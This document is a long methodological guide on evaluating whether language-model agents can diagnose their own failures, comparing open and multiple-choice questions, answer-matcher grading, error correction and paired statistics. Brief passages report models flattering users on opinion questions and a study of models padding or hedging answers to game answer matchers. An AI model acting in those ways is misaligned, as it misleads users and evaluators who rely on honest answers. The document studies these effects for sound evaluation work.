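| Model | Right position, digits in order | Right position, digits shuffled | Right "none", digits in order | Right "none", digits shuffled |
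|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 44.5% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 35.7% | 70.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 62.4% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Shuffling the digits cut LLaMA's accuracy from 71.63% to 35.70%, although the injections were just as strong and the model chose from the same ten digits. The order bias described earlier involved the same options in a different order, but shuffling the digits also adds a step to the task. The label no longer matches the position, so the fourth word might carry the label 7, and the model must find the change and then convert its position to an arbitrary digit.

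LLaMA also gave more false alarms with shuffled digits. It named a position on about 87% of the trials without an injection, so its reports of a change were weak evidence that one had occurred. Still, its 35.70% accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing. The other two models kept more of their accuracy, so the size of this effect in one model is a poor predictor of its size in another.

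A failure taxonomy can require the same translation. An agent that has found a faulty step can usually copy the step's number from the trace, but to report the cause as "F7" it must match what it found to a code. Plain descriptive labels avoid this, although their wording can again give clues to the answer.

Zou and colleagues also found one small group of components inside the models that influences whether a model reports a change, and another that helps select the position. When they reset the first group to its state without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even if the second group still carried the location. A model that answers "none" may therefore still have information about where the change was.

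### Abilities that an open question misses

Lists can make a model look more capable than it is, and open questions can make it look less capable. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the probability of "yes" when asked about an injection was only 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a background document that explained how a model can draw on stored information from earlier text and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the document made the model's answers much better at distinguishing the two cases, as well as more likely to be "yes".

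The document could not reveal the answer, because it was identical whether or not the researchers had injected anything. From it, the model could learn that such changes are possible and how it might detect them. By contrast, "Bread." and the list of nine concepts both included the correct concept. A tester can therefore use general instructions to find out what a model can do without supplying the diagnosis, provided that false alarms do not rise much in control cases.

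However, no single prompt works for every model. With the same document, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at telling injections from controls fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller Qwen model did best, at 84%, with a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. Injections also made this model up to 25.8 percentage points more likely to say "yes" to some unrelated questions that often confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the effect may be a general response to uncertainty.

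Training can also hide an ability, because models often learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The share of all injections that Gemma both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Among the injections it detected, however, the share it named fell slightly, from 43% to 38%, so the change made Gemma more likely to report an injection but no better at naming it.

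*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's answers can lag behind the information in its activations. The researchers altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, to answer the same question. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

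The probe's success doesn't measure hidden self-knowledge, though. It learned from 288 labelled examples, and it found the right sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random, untrained weights, because the injection leaves a trace that is easy to find. The model's own answers also depended on where the researchers made the change. At the same relative strength, the finished model located 89.6% of changes at the first layer but only 37.7% six layers later. So a low score on an open question may reflect one test setting, and a high score may mean only that the change was obvious.

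### What a second model could work out

Song and colleagues' standard for introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model must do better than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. Concept injection is designed to meet this standard, because a second model reading the same text has no evidence of the injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection, because a model may notice that something is odd without representing it as a change to its own internal state. To test this, they added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. The researchers then added a third answer for text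 manipulation. Llama still favoured "injection", Qwen favoured "nothing", and neither could reliably distinguish injection from text manipulation.

The original two answers hid this confusion because they gave a model no way to show that it had mistaken one kind of anomaly for another. Despite this confusion, Zou and colleagues count detecting an internally caused anomaly as introspective access if the report depends on that change and the model has not inferred it from its own output. Noticing an anomaly would be enough for an agent to warn a user, but not to choose a repair.

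Other tests fail to establish even privileged access. In one, models had to predict categories that researchers had derived from the models' activations. The categories reflected whether a model relied more on its own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". It matched or beat the models' published accuracy, by 50% to 46% in one comparison with Llama 3 70B. Predicting the categories that well therefore did not require access to the models' activations.

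The same comparison is possible for a model's knowledge of its own mistakes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on a question. When they could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. When they could not, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success.

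*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such comparisons can miss real self-knowledge. Models tend to fail on the same questions. The three models in the study matched in whether they were right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's activations could predict another's errors well. Where the models differed, a classifier using a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over one using another model's activations on factual questions, and no advantage in mathematics. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), similarly concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

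A tester can apply this to failed tasks by having two models diagnose each other's traces as well as their own. Both need the same trace, question and label list. Suppose the accuracies are:

| Who diagnoses | Model A's failures | Model B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% |

Model A scores 60 on its own failures and 50 on Model B's, while B scores 55 on A's failures and 45 on its own. Both models do better on A's failures, so those are probably just easier to diagnose, which would explain A's higher score on them without self-knowledge. A is also the better diagnoser by five points on both sets. The advantage of diagnosing one's own failures is the sum of the two scores on own failures (60 + 45) minus the sum of the two scores on the other model's (50 + 55), which is zero.

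That result can also be negative, since models in Tsui's experiment corrected errors less often when the errors were in their own turn. If models usually fail for the same reasons, a small advantage may show up only on tasks where only one model failed or where the two failed for different reasons.

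## Grading a diagnosis written without options

Removing the label list eliminates lucky guesses, reminders of possible causes, and the wording clues that let a model trained only on the answer options beat chance, but it also makes grading harder. A computer can check whether a model chose label 4, but someone has to decide whether "the lookup came back garbled and I filled in a number" matches the recorded cause. Mistakes in those decisions affect the open-format score, and therefore the format gap.

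### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching for this job. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the question without options and let it answer in its own words.
2. Separate its final answer from any reasoning that came before.
3. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, the reference answer and the final answer.
4. Ask the matcher whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question, and record 1 or 0.

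The matcher does not need to check whether the reference is right, and the prompt instructs it not to assess correctness. An ordinary judging model has a harder job because it receives the question and the reply without a reference, so it almost has to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues tested several grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a rule-based program can check. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the researchers compared each method's verdicts with the program's:

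| Grading method | Agreement with the program (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Showing Qwen2.5-7B each option alone to accept or reject | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Like Cohen's kappa, Scott's π adjusts for agreement by chance:

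π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 70% of answers are right, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18. On the same answers, a grader that accepts 70% and agrees with the truth 90% of the time has a chance agreement of 0.58 and a π of 0.76.

With multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false positives, in which the model chose the right option for a problem it had not solved unaided. Showing the options one at a time gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. Two methods can therefore produce similar accuracy while marking different answers as correct.

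No program can check answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies to each of two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The matcher Qwen3-4B agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and some larger matchers did as well as a second person. These results cover only the 493 of 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer.

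### Why failure causes are harder to match

Many failures would not pass that filter because they have more than one true cause. If the reference answer for the bank failure mentions only the unreadable balance, a matcher will reject the reply "I invented the figure", even though that reply is true and arguably more important.

Causes can also be described at different levels of detail, and a matcher that sees only the reference cannot check detail that a reply adds. Chandak and colleagues' matcher accepts a reply that is more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" when the reference is "dog", which is safe because every Labrador is a dog. But if the reference is "the tool returned corrupted data" and the model writes "the tool returned corrupted data because of a character-encoding bug", the reply passes because it includes everything in the reference, even if the trace contains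 no evidence of an encoding bug.

The recorded cause may also be wrong, or at least disputed. The annotators in *Repair or Resample?* disagreed about causes. If annotators recorded the wrong cause for 10 of 100 failures, a model that diagnosed all 100 correctly would score about 90%. Testers can avoid much of this problem by planting the faults themselves. For natural failures, several annotators can diagnose each one independently, and the reference answer can list every cause the trace supports. Chandak and colleagues recommend multiple reference answers for questions with several right answers, and suggest a judging model with a rubric for tasks unsuited to matching.

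### Rules for vague, multiple and partly right diagnoses

A tester can divide the reference into parts and ask a yes-or-no question about each. The bank failure has two parts: the tool returned an unreadable value, and the agent invented a figure.

| The model's diagnosis | Unreadable value? | Invented figure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lookup returned garbage, and I made up the balance." | Yes | Yes | Both parts are there in other words |
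| "The balance field was unreadable." | Yes | No | It leaves out what the agent did |
| "I gave the customer a wrong balance." | No | No | It gives the result without a cause |
| "Something went wrong with the tool." | No | No | It would fit a timeout equally well |
| "The data was corrupt, or I misread the request, or the account was closed." | No | No | It does not commit to a cause |
| "The field was unreadable because the bank was upgrading its database." | Yes | No | The trace does not support the upgrade |
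| "The field was unreadable, so I told the customer I had no balance." | Yes | No | The second half is false |

A grader can test a vague answer by asking whether it would also fit a failure with a different cause. If it would, the model has not identified the cause. "I gave the customer a wrong balance" fails this test, but it shows that the model detected a failure, so it should count towards a separate detection score.

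If a reply claims that several things went wrong, the grader can check each claim. A reply that only lists possible causes is not yet a diagnosis, so the tester can tell models in advance to commit to one explanation. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by listing every common cause. The robot study credited any mention of the true cause, which was reasonable for showing that models rarely thought of it but would be too generous in a test that models might learn to exploit.

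For partly right answers, the tester can publish both the share of diagnoses that include every part and the share that include at least one. The tester should count false additions separately, because a confident but false claim about a database upgrade could lead an engineer to investigate the wrong cause. The tester should set these rules before reading any replies and make clear in the question how much detail to give. For the bank diagnosis, the tester could use "Explain what happened and what you did in response", which covers both parts without suggesting either.

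Asking a matcher separate yes-or-no questions is probably safer than asking it for one score between 0 and 1. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had models pad their answers, offer several answers when unsure, or follow the right answer with a contradictory one. These tactics generally did not raise scores and often lowered them, but matchers were more lenient when they could give partial credit. One small matcher gave far higher scores than the others, so testers should check the matcher they use.

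The results are only partly reassuring for failure diagnosis. The hedged answer printed in the study never states the right value, so a matcher would have little reason to accept it. A diagnosis that lists several causes, including the right one, is harder to grade. The tests also used exam questions, whose reference answers are usually more definite than the cause of a failure.

### A grader who knows the expected cause

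Suppose the reference answer is "the agent invented the balance" and the model writes "the figure I gave may not have been reliable". A grader who has just read the reference answer may take this as an admission of invention, while someone who had not read it might think the model meant that the balance was out of date. The reference answer would then have cued the grader to find a diagnosis that the model did not make.

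Even when human graders agree with a matcher, both may be too generous to vague replies. Chandak and colleagues' graders could have made the same mistakes as the matcher because they also saw the reference answer. The MATH comparison avoids this problem because a program graded the answers, but mathematical answers leave less room for interpretation than written diagnoses.

Simply hiding the reference would make grading worse, as the 0.72 for judging without one suggests. When frontier models judged the MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond replies without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were acceptances of wrong answers. A better remedy is to separate reading the reply from deciding whether it is right:

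1. A coder who has not seen the reference reads the reply and writes down each cause it claims, or "no cause stated".
2. The coder marks each claim as definite or only possible.
3. A matcher compares the coded claims with the reference.

For the reply above, the coder would write "the figure may be unreliable; no cause stated", which gives the matcher no reason to conclude that the model admitted inventing the figure. The coder should work without a failure taxonomy, because a list of labels could cue the coder as it does the model. This method takes longer and the coder may omit a detail, so testers should keep the original replies and have a second person code some of them.

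To check for vague matches, the tester can pair each reply with the recorded cause of a different failure by the same agent on a similar task, and see whether the matcher accepts the pair. A vague reply such as "I gave the customer a wrong balance" might match both "the agent invented the balance" and "the agent looked up the wrong account". If the matcher accepts many swapped pairs in which the two failures had different causes, its acceptance of the original pairs is weak evidence that the agent diagnosed its failures.

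Graders should also not know which model or format produced a reply. In the main experiment of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) removed such information before a judging model scored the responses. This blinding prevents graders from favouring a model, but it doesn't prevent the expected answer from cueing them.

### When grading creates a format gap

A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a model diagnoses 40% of failures correctly with or without a label list, and a computer perfectly marks the answers chosen from the list. A strict grader with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.98 would give the answers written without the list a score of 29%, making the model appear 11 points better with the list. A lenient grader with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80 would give them 50%, making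 the model appear 10 points worse with the list.

Gringras's results show why this matters. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 220 matched questions in both formats. A program extracted the chosen option from closed answers, and a judging model scored the open ones. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Questions | Closed | Open | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
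| Opinion questions that tempt the model to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% | −19.6 |
| Popular misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | −5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | −4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | +1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | +9.2 |

The closed and open formats can rank models differently. On the opinion questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1% in the closed format, but GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 75.0% in the open one. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which format produced them.

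Models were scored as agreeing with the user 20 points more often when they saw the options, but we cannot attribute the whole gap to the options. An agreeable option may have made agreement more likely, but the judging model may also have scored the open answers too leniently. Gringras acknowledges that format and scoring changed together. The same judging model scored the open answers about AI, where the gap was near zero, but that comparison used only ten questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +16 points. A model audited 30 open answers about social bias and found no lenient verdicts, but it was not blind to the conditions and no person checked its work.

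Part of the MMLU gap came from three of the 50 questions, which referred to answer options that the open version did not include. For models called directly, without extra processing steps, removing those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Another part of the study shows that a scoring rule can change the results even when the replies stay the same. It measured how scaffolds, software that puts a model through extra steps, affected refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Using a keyword classifier instead of a judging model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the measured change in how DeepSeek V3.2 handled borderline requests was −14.2 points with keywords and +3.6 with the judge. These findings concern scaffolds, so they do not show that grading caused the format gaps in the table. They also do not show that the judge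 was right. A second judging model agreed with it on about 95% of the records compared, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

Answers chosen from a list need checking too. While testing three agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point difference between two of them on the questions about AI. The program that extracted answers had mistaken the pronoun "I" for a chosen option, and correcting the bug reduced the difference to 15 points. Varying the statistical analysis did not reveal the error, which Gringras found by reading the raw replies.

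The tester can grade multiple-choice and free-text answers with the same matcher by replacing each chosen letter with the text of its label. The tester already knows which labels are right, so any wrong verdict on a label is a matcher error. But labels are tidier than free-text answers, so this check probably underestimates the matcher's errors on free text, and people also need to grade a sample of those answers.

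### Correcting for a grader's known errors

That sample can supply estimates of the matcher's sensitivity and specificity. The matcher accepts some right diagnoses and some wrong ones, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to judging models:

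true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a matcher with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 accepts 30% of a model's diagnoses, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.25/0.85, which is 0.294. The correction is small because the matcher's errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, about 294 are right and 706 are wrong. The matcher rejects about 29 of the right ones and accepts about 35 of the wrong ones.

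The errors do not always cancel so neatly:

| Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.059 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.294 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.647 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.000 |

With the first matcher, the raw score is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The last row uses a more lenient matcher, with illustrative error rates from Lee and colleagues. This matcher would accept 30% of diagnoses even if all were wrong. Specificity matters most for hard failures, where few open diagnoses are right and false acceptances can make up much of the score.

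The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. Suppose the 0.30 comes from 300 diagnoses, and the matcher's errors were measured on another 200, of which people judged 100 right and 100 wrong. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.37 for the true rate. Treating the matcher as perfect would give about 0.25 to 0.35, which is too narrow. Because most of the model's diagnoses here are wrong, having people grade more wrong diagnoses would narrow the interval more than having them grade more right ones.

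The correction becomes unstable when the matcher is so poor that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With values of 0.60 and 0.55, for instance, an error of 3 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

A score of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judging model that reported no problems in a batch of agent conversations. If the judge never raises false alarms, the correction formula also gives zero, whatever sensitivity the tester enters. The paper concludes that only independent human data can set an upper bound on the true rate. It also warns against applying a sensitivity measured on one unit to another. For example, a tester cannot use a matcher's error rate on whole diagnoses to correct scores for their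 separate parts.

Error rates measured on one set of answers may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction when a model judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. In a sample built around AI reviews, the judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers also applied those rates to pairs of comments by human reviewers, and they describe the assumption that the rates would be the same there as plausible but untested.

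The same assumption could distort a comparison between two models. Suppose both correctly diagnose 40% of their failures, but one writes plainly and the other hedges. A matcher with a specificity of 0.95 might have a sensitivity of 0.95 for the plain writer and 0.75 for the hedger, giving observed scores of 41% and 33%. Correcting both with an average sensitivity of 0.90 would widen the false difference from 8 points to more than 9. People would have to grade a sample of each model's diagnoses and calculate the matcher's error rates separately for each model to remove the difference.

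## A test that separates diagnosis from the help options give

A tester should first write down the claim that the score will support. For an agent that will work without a list of causes, the claim might be "When this agent fails a banking task, it can say why in 28% of cases", and only an open question can test it. If a company's agent will instead file each failure under one of eight incident codes, the claim is about how well it sorts failures, and a test that shows the eight codes is fair.

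Committing to the sentence early helps expose questions that measure something else. Gringras registered a set of questions in advance as a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, but later realised they tested factual recall about AI. Gringras then added a new set and kept the old one as a control.

The software around a model can also change the test without the tester noticing. One of Gringras's set-ups splits a prompt into parts, sends each part to a separate "worker" call of the model and combines the replies. Of the 150 prompts that were split, 75 contained answer options, but at any one worker position no more than five inputs still had them. Most workers were therefore answering an open question as part of a multiple-choice test. Testers should save the exact text that the model receives.

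### Making failures with known causes

The safest way to know what caused a failure is to introduce the cause deliberately. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* first required its scripted robot to succeed in at least 95% of episodes without any added faults. The paper then introduced one fault per episode and kept the episodes that failed. If the robot had often failed without an added fault, many of those failures would have had some other cause.

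A tester can do the same with the bank agent from the earlier example. A small program between the agent and its lookup tool replaces the balance with "4#1?.x0". The tester uses only tasks that the agent normally completes, and runs each one with and without the fault. Sometimes the agent will correctly tell the customer that the balance is unreadable. When it invents a figure instead, the failure includes both the planted fault and the agent's invention, so somebody still has to read each failed trace and add what the agent did wrong to the reference answer.

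Mistakes such as misreading a request are harder to inject because the agent has to make them itself. If a tester writes a wrong step into the agent's turn and lets the agent continue, the model is then explaining a mistake it did not make. It is better to collect natural cases of these failures, have several annotators diagnose them, and publish the results separately from those for injected faults.

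The runs without a fault supply the successful attempts needed to measure false alarms. They involve the same tasks and tools as the failed runs, so a model cannot tell the two apart by topic.

### Checking that the trace reveals the cause

A wrong diagnosis is poor evidence of inability if the trace never contained the answer. Pathak and Krishna trained small classifiers to predict the cause from the robot's sensor data, and trusted a high score only after three checks:

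- They scrambled the cause labels and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy should then fall to chance, unless the labels are leaking into the data.
- They tested it on camera angles and scene appearances that were absent from its training. It failed if it lost more than a quarter of its margin over chance.
- They kept episodes from the same simulation run together, so that near-copies could not appear in both training and testing.

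Placement failures show why the checks matter. In these failures, the robot could not put an object into a container that was closed, nearly full or out of reach. A classifier named the cause from images 99.8% of the time, but only 60.5% from new camera angles. One of the three faults involved moving the container, and the classifier had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture.

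Agent traces can contain similar giveaways. If only the faulty runs pass through the program that corrupts data, they may be slower or have slightly different timestamps. The tester can send every run through the same program, vary the corruption, and test on tasks and tools that the classifier has not seen. Pathak and Krishna had 2,000 episodes of each failure type for this work. With a few hundred traces, it is more practical to ask people who do not know the faults to read a sample and name the causes. If they succeed, the traces contain the evidence needed to diagnose the faults, but if they fail, a better reader might still find it.

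### Four versions of the question

The tester then puts each failure to the model in four ways. Each version starts in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from the others:

| Version | Trace | Causes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Shown | No list |
| Closed | Shown | All eight |
| Closed without the trace | Hidden | All eight |
| Closed with the true cause removed | Shown | The other seven |

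When the trace is visible, the list should also include "nothing went wrong" and "none of these". Including "nothing went wrong" keeps the list from revealing that the attempt failed, and matches a neutral open question such as "How did this task go? Explain any problem." If only the closed question mentioned a failure, the format gap would include the effect of that hint. With the trace, both versions of the list include "none of these", so they differ only in whether the true cause appears. Without the trace, the model has nothing to judge, so the tester tells it to guess a cause.

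The format gap between the open and closed scores combines every effect of the list, helpful or misleading. The closed score minus the score without the trace shows how much the trace adds once the model has the list. If that difference is small, the closed test has measured little beyond what the model can guess from the labels.

Removing the true cause from the list tests whether the model checked its choice or only took the most plausible label. The closed version with the full list is the control, because it shows how often the model picks "none of these" when the true cause is listed.

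If the claim is about self-knowledge, two models should each diagnose their own failures and the other's. The open version matters most for this comparison because, if the list lifts both models to 95%, neither has much room to show an advantage on its own failures.

### When everything happens in one conversation

If testers cannot start a fresh context for each version, for example because the product keeps its conversation history, they must ask the open question first. Even students did better on open questions after seeing the options, and a model can copy from a list that is still in its context.

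Asking the open question first can also affect the closed answer, because a model that has already given a diagnosis may choose the label closest to it. Rosenthal and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with questions about images. Seven models answered in their own words, then received the same question with their earlier answer printed above the options.

Showing models their own answers had mixed effects on accuracy. On one set of high-resolution images, with capital letters as labels, Gemma-3 rose from 34.6% to 41.0%, while LLaVA-OV stayed at about 73%. The models remained just as sensitive to layout. With lowercase letters on a general-knowledge set, LLaVA-OV's accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 90.9% depending on the punctuation, and the range was almost identical when it saw its own answer. On that set, the models' rankings on open and closed questions were nearly unrelated, and showing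 models their answers did not reliably fix this.

The answers shown to the models were often wrong, so the reminder could easily point to a wrong option. On the general-knowledge set, each model got only 30% to 51% of the open questions right. All seven models were fairly small. Still, the layout results are a good reason not to treat a closed score as uncontaminated just because the model answered an open question first. This arrangement does let the tester see when a model drops its own diagnosis for a listed one, and whether the switch was an improvement.

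A very long list, like the long menus in medical examinations, is a possible compromise between the open and closed formats. The students could not browse the entries, but a model can read all of them at once. The tester should therefore ask the model for a short diagnosis, use search software to find the few closest entries, and let the model choose one or reject them all. A computer can mark the answer, and a model that has not thought of the cause is unlikely to be shown it. *ProbeAgent*'s hundreds of failure descriptions suggest that a list this long is feasible, although someone would have to merge overlapping entries. The search may also miss the right entry if the model words a correct diagnosis unusually.

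### An example with 200 failures

Suppose an agent fails 200 times and the list has eight causes. The agent diagnoses 28% of the failures in the open version, 61% in the closed version and 34% without the trace. These invented results break down as follows:

| | Closed right | Closed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open right | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Open wrong | 74 | 70 | 144 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

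The 34% is high for a list of eight because one cause accounts for 68 of the 200 failures, and the model always names that cause when it can't see the trace. With 0.34 in place of the blind guessing rate, the earlier formula divides the closed score of 0.61 into about 0.28 that the model produced, 0.13 that it recognised and 0.20 that came from the labels.

With the blind guessing rate of one in eight, the same scores would imply that the model recognised the cause in 0.27 of the failures and guessed it correctly in only 0.06. The right guessing rate depends on what the model does when it is unsure. If it falls back on the most common cause, many of the 74 failures that it got right only with the list should have that cause, which the tester can check by counting them. Injecting each fault equally often would avoid most of the problem.

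The table also shows eight failures that the model diagnosed correctly in its own words but got wrong when given the list. Accounting for these losses raises the estimate of recognition. With the list, the model chose correctly on 74 of the 144 failures it had missed (51%). The closed score then divides into 0.24 for diagnoses the model produced itself and kept, 0.19 for those it recognised, and 0.18 due to the labels.

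The list may not have caused all eight losses, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. The tester can measure this variation by asking the open question twice in fresh contexts. If the model diagnoses seven failures correctly only the first time and six only the second time, eight losses are about what ordinary variation would produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find.

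The version without the true cause provides a separate check on the formula. The revised estimate implies that the model recognised the cause in about 38 of the 74 gains and guessed in the other 36. It should therefore choose "none of these" for roughly half of the 74 when the true cause is removed. If it does so for only ten, the formula probably overestimates recognition, unless the model tends to pick a listed cause even when none fits.

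### Testing whether the gap is real

Because each failure appears in both formats, the tester can compare the answers pair by pair. McNemar's test ignores the 118 failures on which both answers were right or both were wrong, since they do not favour either format. If the list made no difference, the other 82 would split about evenly, with 41 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

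z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of items answered correctly only in the closed version, and c is the number answered correctly only in the open version. With b = 74 and c = 8, z is 7.3. Chance rarely produces a value beyond 2, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

Its size is (74 − 8)/200, or 33 points. With n failures, the standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which is 3.9 points here and gives a 95% interval of about 25 to 41. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of failures would widen the interval to about 24 to 42. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls paired comparison a "free" reduction in noise, because different models tend to get the same questions wrong. One model answering in two formats also usually gets the same questions wrong in both.

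When there are few pairs, the choice between versions of McNemar's test can change the conclusion. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed a sign of lung complications and one lost it. The traditional exact test gives p = 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The "mid-p" version subtracts the probability of the observed split from that value, giving 0.039. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5%, while the exact test was unnecessarily conservative.

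Fagerland and colleagues advise against both the exact test and the version with a continuity correction, so testers should check which version their software uses. The evaluation package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 pairs differ and the continuity correction otherwise. All versions lead to the same conclusion for a split of 74 to 8.

Pathak and Krishna's results show why the pair counts are worth publishing. Pixtral made 3 correct open diagnoses and 15 correct closed ones, but their paper does not report how many cases it got right both ways. The split between cases it got right only with the list and only without it could be anything from 12–0 to 15–3. Either extreme would be significant (exact p = 0.0005 and 0.008), but readers cannot tell whether the list made the model miss any cases it diagnosed correctly without it.

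A statistically significant result can also be uninteresting. When Qwen could no longer abstain, its grasp score rose significantly (p = 0.001) but stayed below the majority-class baseline.

### Failures from the same task

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. That assumption fails if the 200 failures come from 40 tasks with five failures each, because a list that helps with one failed balance lookup will probably help with another from the same task. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

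For groups of equal size m, Miller's method multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. With five failures per task and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2. The interval for the 33-point gap then widens from 25–41 to about 22–44.

When groups differ in size, the tester can use a bootstrap by drawing 40 tasks at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the gap from all their failures, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gaps is the interval. Chandrahas's package can resample whole groups in this way. Repeated answers to the same failure, including answers to shuffled lists, also belong in the same group. Neglecting such details is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software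 reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### How many failures to collect

A gap of 33 points is easy to detect, but a gap of 10 needs more data. The number depends on how often the two formats disagree. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula published by Connor in 1987:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

Here g is the gap and d is the share of failures that the model gets right in only one format. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a 5% risk of a false positive. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, d can be as small as the gap itself, and its upper limit is the value expected if the two results were unrelated. For an open score of 28% and a closed score of 38%, that range is 10% to 45%:

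| Failures right in only one format | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 77 |
| 25% | 194 |
| 41%, as in the example | 320 |
| 45% | 349 |

A small pilot can estimate d. If d is 41% and the failures again come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the test needs about 700 failures from 140 tasks, up from 320 failures. Using more tasks with fewer failures each would reduce the total number of failures needed.

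When failures are scarce, asking each question several times helps detect smaller differences between models. In Miller's worked example of 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition averages out a model's inconsistency, but it cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get more consistent answers, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

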